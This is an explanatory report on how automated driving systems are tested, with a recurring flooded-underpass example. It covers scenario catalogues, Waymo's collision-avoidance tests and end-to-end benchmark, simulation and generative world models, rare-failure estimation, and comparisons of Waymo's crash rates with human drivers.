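Some combinations of test conditions are impossible. For example, nine ordinary cars ahead of the self-driving car can't get through 90 cm of water. Engineers learn nothing from a failure in such a test, so they have to exclude it or replace the cars with tall trucks.

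Engineers can also start from a recorded drive. As *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) explains, the recording is already a concrete scenario, and engineers can assign it to a logical scenario if all its values fall within that scenario's ranges. If no logical scenario fits, the catalogue has a gap.

### Deciding what counts as a pass

A scenario becomes a test case only once it has pass and fail criteria, according to *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving* (2020). For the underpass, reasonable criteria might be:

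- If the water is deeper than 30 cm, the car stops before reaching it and does not enter later.
- If the water is shallower than 10 cm, the car drives through.
- The car does not brake so hard that an attentive driver behind would hit it.

Without the rule for shallow water, a car that stopped at every puddle would get a perfect score. The words "does not enter later" rule out stopping and then proceeding, as Waymo's cars did at school buses.

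The international standards body ISO (2022) published ISO 34502, a framework for this kind of testing. Japan formulated it, according to the industry ministry METI's *New International Standard Issued for the Scenario-Based Safety Evaluation Framework* (2022). The scope text from BSI, the British standards body, shows that the standard gives guidance for limited-access highways and excludes misuse and cybersecurity. It therefore doesn't cover a flooded city underpass, though engineers can use its method there.

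*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes two kinds of criterion that ISO 34502 allows. A developer can set a limit on how often the system behaves dangerously, or require it to avoid every accident that a competent and careful human driver would avoid. The second criterion is hard to apply to floods, because nobody has good data on what careful drivers do when they reach water of unknown depth.

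### From a million tests to a manageable number

If engineers test ten values of each of the six parameters, the underpass alone produces a million concrete scenarios. At 30 seconds each, the tests would take one computer running in real time about 8,300 hours, or 1,000 computers a little over eight hours. But the number of scenarios multiplies with each added parameter, which engineers call the parameter explosion. With four more, such as rain, water colour, road slope and dirt on the camera, there are 10 billion combinations, and the same 1,000 computers would need more than nine years.

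Menzel and colleagues point to three methods for choosing fewer tests, including equivalence classes and boundary tests. An equivalence class groups values that should lead to the same behaviour. Water depth might have three classes: shallow, doubtful and too deep. If all six parameters have three classes, the million tests shrink to 3⁶, or 729. Boundary tests check values on either side of a limit, such as 28 and 32 cm, because mistakes are more likely there.

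Combinatorial methods reduce the number of tests further by covering every pair of classes from different parameters at least once. For six parameters with three classes each, 18 well-chosen tests are enough. But the classes of any three parameters can combine in 27 ways, and 18 tests can cover at most 18 of them. If the car fails only when the water is deep, the light is low and another car is close behind, the tests may well miss that failure.

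Random sampling requires no assumptions about classes. If the car fails in 1% of all combinations, 300 random tests have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. If it fails in one combination in 10,000, engineers need about 30,000 tests for the same chance.

A search uses earlier results to choose the next test. Suppose a car can stop gently before the water only from speeds up to about 26 mph. If the car passes at 5 mph and fails at 50, the search tests the speed halfway between and keeps halving the interval that contains the limit. Six more tests find the limit to within 1 mph, while a grid with steps of 5 mph would only place it between 25 and 30. A search works well when failures lie next to each other, but it can miss an isolated one. It also uses different tests for every software version, which makes versions hard to compare.

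None of these methods measures coverage well, as Menzel and colleagues concede for the three they discuss. Some combinations are far more common or more harmful than others, so testing 90% of them doesn't cover 90% of the danger. A car that passes 99% of a grid may likewise fail much more or much less than 1% of the time on the road.

### Waymo's tests against an attentive driver

Waymo described one such programme in detail when it prepared to carry passengers without a human driver in San Francisco and central Phoenix. The tests cover urgent situations in which another road user does something surprising, such as running a red light. Waymo's system has to do at least as well as a computer model of an unimpaired human driver whose eyes are always on the danger.

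Waymo's model driver never looks away from the road, as every real driver sometimes does. Waymo fitted its response time to recordings of human drivers, who react later when a danger develops gradually. For each emergency, Waymo tests braking, swerving left and swerving right, and uses whichever turns out best, an advantage no human has. In reconstructions of real fatal crashes, substituting the model for the driver who had to respond prevented 84% of the serious injury risk. This makes the model a demanding benchmark for emergencies, though parts of it depend on expert judgement.

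Waymo's engineers built scenarios by combining types of road user, manoeuvre and road layout, then removed combinations that could not lead to a conflict. They compared the result with police crash records, studies that film ordinary drivers, and Waymo's own recordings. For San Francisco, they started with the catalogue for suburban Chandler, Arizona. Groups of more than 20 pedestrians within ten seconds were 50 times as likely in San Francisco as in Chandler, so Waymo added scenarios in which someone suddenly leaves a crowd. In another new scenario, a person jumps from the back of a double-parked truck.

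The final set had over 13,000 scenarios, 48% of them with a pedestrian or cyclist. Waymo sorted them into 35 groups by type of conflict and counted collisions and likely serious injuries in each. The system matched or beat the model in every group. Grouping the scenarios prevents good results with cars from hiding bad results with cyclists, but the system can still fail individual scenarios that the model passes. Kusano and colleagues published no collision counts, so outsiders cannot tell how narrowly the system passed.

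Waymo ran all the scored tests in simulation. To check the simulator, it repeated about 70 scenarios on a test track with soft mannequins and required the simulation to produce at least as many collisions as the track. The company also reran the whole evaluation with simulated light fog.

Conclusions drawn from collision counts still depend heavily on the people who interpret them. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, a new software version had more simulated collisions than the previous one because it braked early, whereas the old version had passed close by the pedestrian. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and accepted it, which may have been the right decision.

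These tests reveal little about floods, closed lanes or stopped school buses, because the danger in those cases usually doesn't come from another road user doing something unexpected. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes Waymo's other methods for such cases, including further scenario tests of basic driving skills.

The results are also four years old and cover only roads with speed limits of 30 mph or less. Waymo has since taken its cars onto freeways. Kusano and colleagues expected the programme to keep changing and were already creating more of its scenarios with simulated sensor data. It is unclear how large the catalogue is now or whether Waymo still uses the same driver model. Waymo's more recent public work also searches ordinary driving logs for rare events, including many that no other driver causes.

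### Test sets mined from driving logs

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo chose the rare scenes in its end-to-end dataset. Waymo first used rules to search its software's automatic labels for 11 categories of event. In a trial on 6.4 million miles of recordings, the rules selected 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%. People then reviewed the selection and kept 30% of it, or about 0.03% of all the miles. Waymo's web page for the related contest, *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, gives a frequency of less than 0.003%, but the published count supports the higher figure.

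The rules look for flooded roads, closures that change the car's route and uniformed people directing traffic. A "Spotlight" category contains especially hard cases that Waymo found by having Gemini search for unusual objects. But automatic labels can hide the most useful cases, because a rule that searches for floods will miss one that the software has labeled as dry road.

Each segment in the finished set lasts 20 seconds. A planner receives camera images, the car's recent movement, and a rough direction such as "left", and predicts the car's path for the next five seconds. To score the prediction, Waymo first had human raters choose the critical moment in each segment and three possible paths from there. Raters start each path at 10 points, then deduct 2 for a problem with safety, legality or reaction time, and 1 for needless braking or inefficiency. They can deduct more when several faults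 occur together.

A prediction earns the full rating *s* of a path if it stays close enough to it. Let Δ_lng and Δ_lat be its distance from the rated path along and across the road, and τ_lng and τ_lat the tolerances. The score is

*s* × 0.1^max(max(Δ_lng/τ_lng, Δ_lat/τ_lat) − 1, 0).

The planner gets the best score from the three paths, averaged over the positions at three and five seconds. Predictions far from all three get 4 points. At 25 mph or more, the tolerance at five seconds is 7.2 metres along the road and 1.8 metres across it. A prediction 9 metres too far along a path rated 10 exceeds this and scores about 5.6 for that position.

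This tolerance is wide for a flood. If the best-rated path brakes from 25 mph and stops 3 metres before the water, a planner that brakes more softly could stop 7 metres further on. The car would be 4 metres into the water, and the planner would still receive the full score.

The human ratings seem better than the older measure, the average distance from the path the car actually took. In the *WOD-E2E* supplement (2026), Waymo ran the rated paths in a simulator where other road users could react. The ratings picked the same best path as the simulator's safety and progress measures in 82% of cases, compared with 51% for the distance measure. The simulation did not test how the planners themselves would drive.

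The main test doesn't either. It is open-loop because Xu and colleagues found realistic sensor simulation too expensive. They also told raters to choose a moment when the car had already begun to react. The recent movement given to a planner can therefore include the start of the correct response, so a planner could again score well by copying the last action.

The best scores have risen slowly. In January 2026, *FROST-Drive* (2026) listed a planner called RAP in first place with 8.043. *DriveMA* (2026) reached 8.079 in May. The highest published score is now 8.135, from *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026). Seo and Joa added a small trained controller to an existing model that writes out its reasoning before planning. The controller adjusts how strongly the reasoning affects the plan. In a separate closed-loop simulation, the car passed 262 of 300 scenes with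 the controller and 252 without it, a difference that could partly be chance.

Some developers train directly on the rater score, so a high score is weaker evidence that their systems drive well in general. Among the methods compared in *NativeDrive* (2026), the best score without reinforcement learning was 7.86.

A planner can also make serious mistakes and still average near 8. For example, one that scores 9 in 82% of scenes and 4 in the rest averages 8.1. Planners do worse on the hardest cases. A smaller version of *DriveMA* scored 8.06 overall but 7.25 on Spotlight. *NoRD* (2026) reports 8.31 for manoeuvres on single-lane roads, 7.70 for the category that includes floods, and 6.53 for Spotlight.

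Floods share a category with animals, furniture and other debris, and Waymo has not published how many floods the category contains. If they make up 5% of it, they account for less than half a percent of the overall score. A planner whose score dropped from 8 to 4 on every flood would then lose only about 0.02 points overall, less than the gap between the two best published methods.

### Situations missing from the catalogue

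The main objection to this kind of testing is that a catalogue contains only what someone has imagined or recorded. The underpass scenario above has no parameter for current, so no number of tests based on it would show how a car responds to moving water, such as the current that swept the San Antonio car into Salado Creek.

Crash databases help because they include accidents engineers might never have thought of. But police reports often lack detail about the seconds before a crash, and many minor crashes never reach the police. These records also mostly describe human mistakes, and software can make the same mistake for a different reason. Waymo's software passed a school bus to get out of its way, while a person would probably do so for another reason, such as impatience.

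A structured hazard analysis combines roads, road users, actions and faults, so it can produce situations that nobody has experienced, but only from the elements on its lists. In *Evidence-based derivation of base scenarios for the highway*, German researchers tried to describe driving on the Autobahn as completely as possible. They added scenarios to close gaps in existing schemes, then showed that software could recognise the scenarios in recorded traffic. This is good evidence that the catalogue fits ordinary motorway driving, but city streets have many more kinds of interaction.

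Fleet recordings can expose gaps in a scenario catalogue. Before launching in San Francisco, Waymo reviewed 419 simulated collisions based on moments when a test driver took over. Its catalogue did not cover 106 of them (25%), including 46 that involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unexpected ways. Waymo added the missing scenarios. The gap was probably smaller for everyday conflicts, since the reviewed collisions came from difficult moments, but it was large for a company with more than ten years of road testing.

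The rate at which new types appear gives a rough idea of how much is still missing. A standard estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the number of types that have occurred exactly once. If engineers have recorded *n* events and *n*₁ types have appeared only once, the chance that the next event is of a new type is about

*n*₁ / *n*.

If 20 types have been seen only once among 1,000 recorded events, the chance that the next event is a new type is about 2%. If that chance falls as the fleet drives further, the catalogue is covering more of what happens on those roads. Kusano and colleagues claim that their catalogue converges on a representative set, but they published only one count of missing events, which was 106. Several later counts, each with a smaller share missing, would make the claim much more convincing.

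Even a low rate of new event types is limited evidence. The rate depends on how finely engineers divide events into types, and a harmless new type raises it as much as a deadly one. It also applies only to conditions like those already recorded, so a new city or an unusual storm can raise it again.

Incomplete catalogues may not explain Waymo's flood failures. Xu and colleagues published their search rules, which included flooded roads, in October 2025, six months before the accident in San Antonio. Waymo had therefore already considered floods and could search its recordings for them. But it made that dataset for outside researchers and has not published which flood tests its own software had to pass.

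## Testing in simulated and generated worlds

To run a test such as the flooded underpass, engineers need a simulator that computes what the car's sensors would detect and how the car would move. The scenes can come from recordings, hand-built models, reconstructions of real streets, or a generative neural network.

### Recorded and hand-built scenes

In log replay, the simulator plays back a recorded drive. In the simplest version, the tested software's decisions don't affect what comes next. Other versions let the tested car move freely while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. *Lao Siji* (2026) reports tests of this second kind on a driving model adapted from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system.

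Replayed road users that can't react cause crashes that would probably not happen in real traffic. Suppose the recorded car drove at 40 mph with another car 1.5 seconds behind it, and the new software brakes gently for water, at 3 metres per second squared. The replayed car behind continues at 40 mph and hits the tested car after about four seconds, when it is travelling 28 mph faster. The software then fails the test even though it was right to brake. Engineers know about this weakness. In *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025), about 30% of participants emphasised a lack of dynamic simulation.

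Some scores on recordings partly predict results in closed-loop tests. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) lists eight planners with results on both NAVSIM, which uses recordings, and the closed-loop Bench2Drive. The two rankings largely agree, with a rank correlation of about 0.9. But SafeDrive scores three points higher than Hydra-NeXt on NAVSIM and successfully completes fewer routes on Bench2Drive, 42% compared with 50%. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found almost no correlation between closed-loop results and an older measure, the average distance from the human driver's path. Both studies used simulators for their closed-loop results, so they don't show how well either kind of test predicts driving on real roads.

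In a hand-built simulator such as CARLA, designers model the roads, buildings and vehicles, and a physics engine calculates how everything moves. Engineers can repeat a scene exactly and change one value at a time. They also know the true position of every object, so they can easily tell whether the car passed the test. However, the images look artificial, and a network trained on real camera images may respond to them differently than it would on a street.

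### Scenes reconstructed from recordings

Reconstruction makes the images more realistic by starting from a recording of a real street. A common method is Gaussian splatting, which represents the street as a very large number of small, blurry, coloured 3D blobs. Software adjusts the blobs until they reproduce the recorded images, then draws the street from positions where the camera never was. The tested car can therefore brake or steer differently from the recorded one.

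*Cam2Sim* (Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with plain CARLA on a 450-metre residential street in Munich. A research car with a simple steering network completed the real street in all three runs at 20 km/h. In a CARLA model of the street, the same network failed all three runs after about a fifth of the route. When the researchers replaced CARLA's images with reconstructed ones, it completed all three.

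The realistic images clearly helped, but in the reconstructed street the car was still outside the corridor of the real drives 67% of the time, by about half a metre on average. A deviation of that size may be harmless on a quiet street, but not beside a row of cones. The reconstruction also contained only parked vehicles. Three successful runs are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level.

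NVIDIA's open-source simulator, AlpaSim, also uses reconstructed scenes. *FlashDrive* (2026) used it to check whether a faster version of a driving model still drove well. On 100 recorded clips, the collision rate was 0.15 for the faster version and 0.19 for the original, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The original also left the road at a rate of 0.41. This high rate could reflect poor driving, faults in the simulated scenes, or both.

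Recordings from other people's cars can widen the choice of scenes. *Dash2Sim* (2026) turns ordinary dashcam videos into closed-loop tests, and 2,201 of its scenes, from 17 cities, passed a strict check that the recovered roads, objects and movements fitted together. But reconstruction can only reproduce what a camera filmed, so a recording of a dry underpass can't provide a flooded one.

### Waymo's World Model

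A generative world model removes that limit. It is a network that predicts what the sensors will pick up next. In general form, it draws the next sensor readings *oₜ₊₁* from a learned distribution

*P*(*oₜ₊₁* | *o*₁, …, *oₜ*, *aₜ*, *c*),

where *o*₁ to *oₜ* are the readings so far, *aₜ* is the car's latest action, and *c* is whatever the engineers have asked for, such as fog. The simulator feeds each prediction back in to produce the next, so it can continue a scene that no camera ever recorded.

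Waymo announced its World Model on 6 February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026). Waymo built it on Genie 3, a general world model from Google DeepMind that learned from a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo's own recordings contain few tornadoes or elephants, but Genie 3 can draw on videos from elsewhere. Waymo then trained the model further to produce lidar measurements as well as camera images. Waymo (2026) describes three ways to control a scene:

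- Driving actions change what the car does. Engineers can take a recorded drive in which the car gave way and check whether it could safely have continued.
- Scene layout sets the roads, the traffic signals and the behaviour of other road users.
- Written instructions change the weather or the time of day, or describe an entirely new scene.

The model can also convert an ordinary phone or dashcam video into what Waymo's cameras and lidar would have recorded. In principle, Waymo could turn a resident's video of a flooded street into a test. A more efficient version of the model runs longer scenes, such as a slow negotiation in a narrow lane.

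Waymo says that reconstructed scenes break down visually when the simulated route differs too much from the recorded one, and that its World Model stays realistic. This is plausible because a generative model can fill in what the recording lacks, though what it fills in is a guess. Waymo published videos but no figures on how closely the generated lidar or the car's behaviour matches reality.

Other companies use similar methods. Tesla generates only camera video, because its cars carry no lidar. Wayve, a British company, generates driving video with its GAIA models. Besides AlpaSim, NVIDIA has an internal simulator based on neural reconstruction, and it has published measurements of how well that simulator predicts some features of real driving.

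### The flood in the February videos

One of Waymo's videos shows a suburban cul-de-sac under standing floodwater, with furniture floating in it. Waymo published the video about ten weeks before the current swept its car into Salado Creek, so the company could already generate flooded streets before the accident and had at least considered them as a test.

The video doesn't show that Waymo had tested its driving software on floods, or that the software running in April had passed such a test. It also lacks two important features of the San Antonio accident, a fast road and a current. The Next Web (2026) reported that a Waymo spokesperson described the problem as "specific to higher-speed roadways". Software that stops correctly in the cul-de-sac could still fail to stop at 40 mph.

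Waymo said the car had detected the flood and continued at reduced speed, and Navarro and Clayton (2026) reported the same in *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*. A lack of realistic images may therefore not have been the problem with Waymo's tests either. To test the car's response, engineers could leave out the images and give the planning software the information directly: water ahead, depth unknown, speed limit 40 mph. A much cheaper simulator can do this, provided someone has decided the car must stop.

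### Estimating how often a rare failure happens

Once engineers can simulate a failure, they will also want to know how often it would happen. The obvious method is to draw scenarios at random, as often as they occur in real traffic, and count the failures. Let *r* be the true failure rate per run and *n* the number of runs. The typical relative error of the estimate is then about

1 / √(*nr*).

For an error of 10%, engineers need *n* = 100/*r* runs. If the car fails once in a million runs, they need 100 million. At 30 seconds per run, that would take 1,000 computers about five weeks, and every new software version could require repeating all the runs.

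Importance sampling needs far fewer runs. Engineers deliberately make dangerous scenarios more common, then correct for having done so. If scenario *x* has probability *p*(*x*) in real traffic and *q*(*x*) in the altered simulator, each failure counts with a weight of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*):

estimate of *r* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ *I*(*xᵢ*) × *p*(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*),

where *I*(*xᵢ*) is 1 if the car fails in run *i* and 0 if it passes.

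Suppose deep water occurs in 1 run in 100,000 and the car fails in a tenth of those runs, so *r* is one in a million. Engineers put deep water into half of 2,000 runs, and the car fails about 100 times. Each failure has a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.00002 / 2,000, which is one in a million. The error is again about 10%, but the test needs only 2,000 runs instead of 100 million.

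This method requires engineers to know roughly which conditions cause failures. Suppose the car also fails in one in a million of the runs without deep water, for a reason nobody has thought of. The true failure rate is then about two in a million. Only 1,000 of the 2,000 runs have no deep water, so there is a 99.9% chance that this second failure never appears. If it doesn't, the engineers will report half the true rate, with an error margin of 10%. If it does, it has a weight of 2 and raises the estimate to about one in a thousand. The method is right on average over many repetitions, but almost any single result is misleading.

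Long scenes make this harder, because the weight of a run is the product of the weights of all its altered steps. If the simulator makes each of 20 manoeuvres twice as likely as in real traffic, a run that contains all of them has a weight of about one millionth. A few runs with unusually large weights can dominate the estimate. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* notes that importance sampling can become severely inefficient in complex scenes for this reason, and that many methods therefore handle only short scenes with few moving objects.

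### Simulated drivers that look for trouble

In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) at the University of Michigan let the surrounding vehicles drive normally most of the time and trained them to make a hostile move at selected moments. Because only a few moves change, the weights stay manageable.

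*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) improved the training by using only the safety-critical moments of a drive. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the network learns from every moment, although in almost all of them no decision could lead to a crash. If only 10 of 10,000 moments matter, the useful information is almost lost among the rest.

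Feng and colleagues tested a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, on a highway track and an urban track. The surrounding traffic was simulated, so a hostile move could not hurt anyone. They claim that the method makes evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. At that rate, 1,000 to 100,000 runs could replace the 100 million in the earlier example.

They also claim that the speed-up does not bias the result. That claim depends on the model of normal traffic, because the weights use *p*(*x*) from recorded human driving. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the model assumes, the estimated crash rate will be wrong, however many runs the engineers add. The method also speeds up testing only for dangers that the simulated vehicles can cause, such as sudden braking or cutting in, and not for dangers such as flooded roads.

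For floods, *p*(*x*) is largely unknown. Nobody has good figures for how often a robotaxi reaches 40 cm of moving water on a 40 mph road. If engineers assume one encounter per million miles and the true figure is one per 100,000, their estimate of the failure rate will be ten times too low. *Test case sampling optimization for safety validation of automated driving systems* (Qian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies a better way of selecting recorded cases to a very large study of everyday driving, but better selection helps only with events that the recordings contain.

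### What a generated flood has to reproduce

A generated flood can look convincing and still be a bad test. Real water leaves gaps in lidar data that depend on the beam's angle and how rough the water is. If a world model generates lidar returns from the water as though it were tarmac, the test is too hard because the car loses one of its best clues, while a clean gap with sharp edges may make the test too easy.

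Researchers can check a generated flood against the FRED recordings from Brisbane. Its lidar data should have similar gaps at similar distances. Lidar models with realistic gaps already exist for other conditions. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies and found 14 that modelled lidar, including effects such as missing points and signals weakening in bad weather. Three studies tested real sensors or vehicles in chambers with artificial rain, fog or spray.

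Depth is a harder problem. The network only has to generate video, and floods of different depths can look the same, so the simulator may have no value for depth. But the pass criteria for the underpass depend on depth, and without a value engineers can't say whether a car that drove through passed or failed. The same problem arises with the current.

The tyre grip assumed in a simulation can also change the test result, even when every image stays the same. Suppose a car travelling at 40 mph detects water 40 metres ahead and brakes after half a second. If the simulator assumes dry-road braking at 6 metres per second squared, the car stops after about 36 metres and passes the test. If the real road is wet and allows only 3 metres per second squared, the car enters the water at about 26 mph.

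One solution is to have a physics engine calculate the water depth, the current and the forces on the car, and use the world model only to generate the sensor data. Waymo's controls for scene layout and weather might allow something like this, but the company has not described any control for water depth or tire grip.

A world model's own training may also cover floods poorly. Genie 3's training videos presumably include many floods, which should help it generate realistic-looking water. But people tend to film dramatic floods, and videos don't record the water's depth. The lidar output draws on a narrower range of data, because Waymo had to train the model to generate what its own sensors would measure, and its cars have rarely driven into floods. The generated lidar may therefore be least reliable where Waymo most needs a simulator. This is an inference from how Waymo describes the training,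 and comparisons with real flood recordings could prove it wrong.

### Simulated and real results compared

The most direct way to judge a simulator is to run the same test in it and on a real vehicle. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, did this with a small model car on indoor tracks. They tested an end-to-end network that used a camera and a modular system that used lidar. They also tried mixed reality, in which the real car drives on the real track while software adds virtual objects to its sensor data. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or with the car off the track:

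| Test | Real car | Simulator | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy obstacles, both systems | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Hard obstacles, end-to-end | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard obstacles, modular | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| New room, end-to-end | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| New room, modular | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The simulator overestimated performance in some tests and underestimated it in others. On the hard obstacles it reversed the ranking of the two systems, so a team that relied on it would have chosen the worse one. The new-room test is the most relevant to unfamiliar conditions. The end-to-end network had learned in one room and failed every time in another, but the simulated version of the second room was apparently too clean to cause the problem.

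The researchers then gave the modular system the exact positions of the hard obstacles, so it no longer had to detect them. It completed all eight runs, both in the simulator and on the real track. Perception had therefore caused the failures on the real track, which had not appeared in the simulator because its lidar data was too good. The simulated car also moved differently, with left turns about 45% tighter than the real car's, but this affected the results less.

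Mixed reality matched the real failure counts in every row. It still needs a real car and a track, and a virtual flood would be harder to add than a virtual box because the water would have to reflect the surroundings in the camera image and push against the wheels. The tests also used few runs and an indoor model car, which is very different from a robotaxi. The results show how a simulator can be misleading, but they don't measure how often commercial simulators are.

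NVIDIA's researchers had much better results for ordinary driving. In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) reconstructed real drives in the company's internal simulator and drove them again with the same software. The correlation between simulated and real values was above 0.9 for both the closest distance to another vehicle and how well the car stayed centred in its lane.

With such a strong correlation, a few real drives and many simulated ones can give a precise estimate. Let *F* be the real measurement and *G* the simulated one for the same drive. The estimate is

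average of (*F* − *βG*) over the paired drives + average of *βG* over the extra simulated drives,

where *β* adjusts for how strongly the two vary together. If the simulator always puts other vehicles a metre too close, the error cancels out, because it appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus. A simulator can therefore be inaccurate and still useful, as long as its errors are consistent. At intersections, 138 paired drives and 781 extra simulated ones gave an estimate of the average closest distance as precise as 807 real drives would have.

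The method depends on that correlation. In a second experiment, with a four-legged robot, the correlation between simulated and real results was only 0.07, and the extra simulations reduced the variance by less than 1%. Luo and colleagues also stress that their method estimates averages, and that rare, severe cases need separate work. If a car fails in one drive in a million, 138 paired drives will almost certainly contain no failure, so they can't show whether the simulator reproduces failures accurately.

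Few studies check every step from a simulator's realism to a correct test result. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues reviewed 235 studies, of which 61 reported measures from more than one of four groups: sensor data, the driving system's behaviour, vehicle movement and safety outcomes. Only 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions. A study that makes simulated fog look more realistic may be useful, but it doesn't show that a car that passes a test in that fog would also pass on the road.

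### Finding a failure and measuring its rate

An imperfect simulator can be good enough to find failures, because engineers can check each one. Suppose a car would fail in 10 of 10 million real situations, and a simulation of the same situations reproduces five of these failures but adds 100 that could never happen. Engineers can review all 105, repeat the plausible ones on a test track and fix the five real faults. But if they used the simulator to estimate the failure rate, the estimate would be about ten times too high.

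More simulated runs reduce the random error in an estimated failure rate, but they don't correct for differences between the simulator and real driving. In the tests with the model car, a million simulated runs of the modular system might have given a very precise rate near zero, while the real car failed half the time. To estimate the real rate, engineers have to know how often the simulator produces failures that wouldn't happen in reality and how often it misses ones that would. They can learn this only by comparing simulated runs with real driving.

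A search for failures can tolerate more simulator error, but it can still miss real failures. When the simulator produces a false failure, engineers discover the mistake when they check it, but they have nothing to check when it misses a real one. If a simulator makes floods too easy, software that drives into real ones will pass the test.

Waymo could use the San Antonio accident to check whether its simulation reproduces a real failure. According to Waymo's *Simulation City* (2021), the company was already using simulation to evaluate how its software would have performed in real fatal crashes. If engineers reconstructed the flooded road and ran the software from April on it, the simulated car should slow down and drive into the water, as the real one did. If it stopped, the simulation would be missing something that mattered on the real road. If it drove in, and then stopped when running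 the updated software, that would be good evidence that the update fixes this failure, though one accident is far too little to calibrate a failure rate.

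## What millions of safe miles show about rare conditions

Real driving avoids the errors of a simulator, but measuring how often a rare failure happens takes a very large number of miles. Waymo has published the longest record of driverless miles in the US, and its record on ordinary roads is very good. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had counted 271.3 million miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Three months earlier, the total was about 220 million (Waymo, 2026).

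The table compares Waymo's crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It includes crashes that were not Waymo's fault. The counts are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes.

| Outcome | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
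| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Chance is very unlikely to explain these differences. Three is a small number of serious crashes, so the long-run average for that distance could be as high as 8.8 serious crashes, at the 95% confidence level. Even that would be 85% below the human figure.

The improvement varies by type of crash. Single-vehicle injury crashes fell by 97%, and injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%. Front-to-rear crashes fell by only 48% and made up almost half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes.

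### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Waymo takes its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA. For human drivers, it uses police reports and official mileage estimates from the same counties, and leaves out freeways. It then makes the two sets of figures comparable in three ways:

- It counts crashed vehicles, not crashes. If two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other, that is two crashed vehicles in 200 miles.
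- It raises the human injury figure, because about 32% of injury crashes never reach the police. Without this correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.
- It gives more weight to the parts of a city where its cars drive most, since crash rates differ between neighbourhoods.

Waymo can't adjust for the time of day, because the public mileage figures for human drivers are annual averages.

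Empty cars also lower the injury rate, since they have nobody inside who could be hurt. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. But Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by the same 82%.

### Outside checks

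Waymo's researchers published peer-reviewed comparisons covering 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles. The current figures use the same methods, so reviewers have checked the approach but not the latest numbers.

The best outside check is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. The researchers read accounts of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75% lower). Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

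The study is a preprint and relies on Waymo's own mileage. Two of its authors had also written a checklist for such studies with Waymo staff, but the team built its benchmark separately from Waymo's. The two benchmarks differ greatly in San Francisco, where Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and Teoh and colleagues use about 1.3. The lower figure covers the wider urban area, including Oakland, and is not corrected for unreported crashes. With that correction it would be about 1.9, and Waymo's current rate of 0.67 would be 64% lower, compared with 90% lower than Waymo's own benchmark. The size of the benefit therefore depends on the benchmark, but it is large with either.

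Newer cars have better safety equipment, so comparing Waymo with the average human driver could overstate its advantage. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to test this using insurance claims from 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of using mileage. Its results are consistent with the insurance findings, though this method can't show how often cars crash.

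None of these studies provides much evidence about unfamiliar conditions. Only two of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study happened on wet roads, and we can't calculate a crash rate because there are no mileage figures by weather.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a car has completed *n* trials without a failure, and let *p* be its true chance of failing in each. If the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is

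(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ *e*^(−*np*).

This falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about

3 / *n*.

After 100 trials without a failure, for example, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. The rule also works for miles if *n* is the distance driven, which gives a failure rate per mile.

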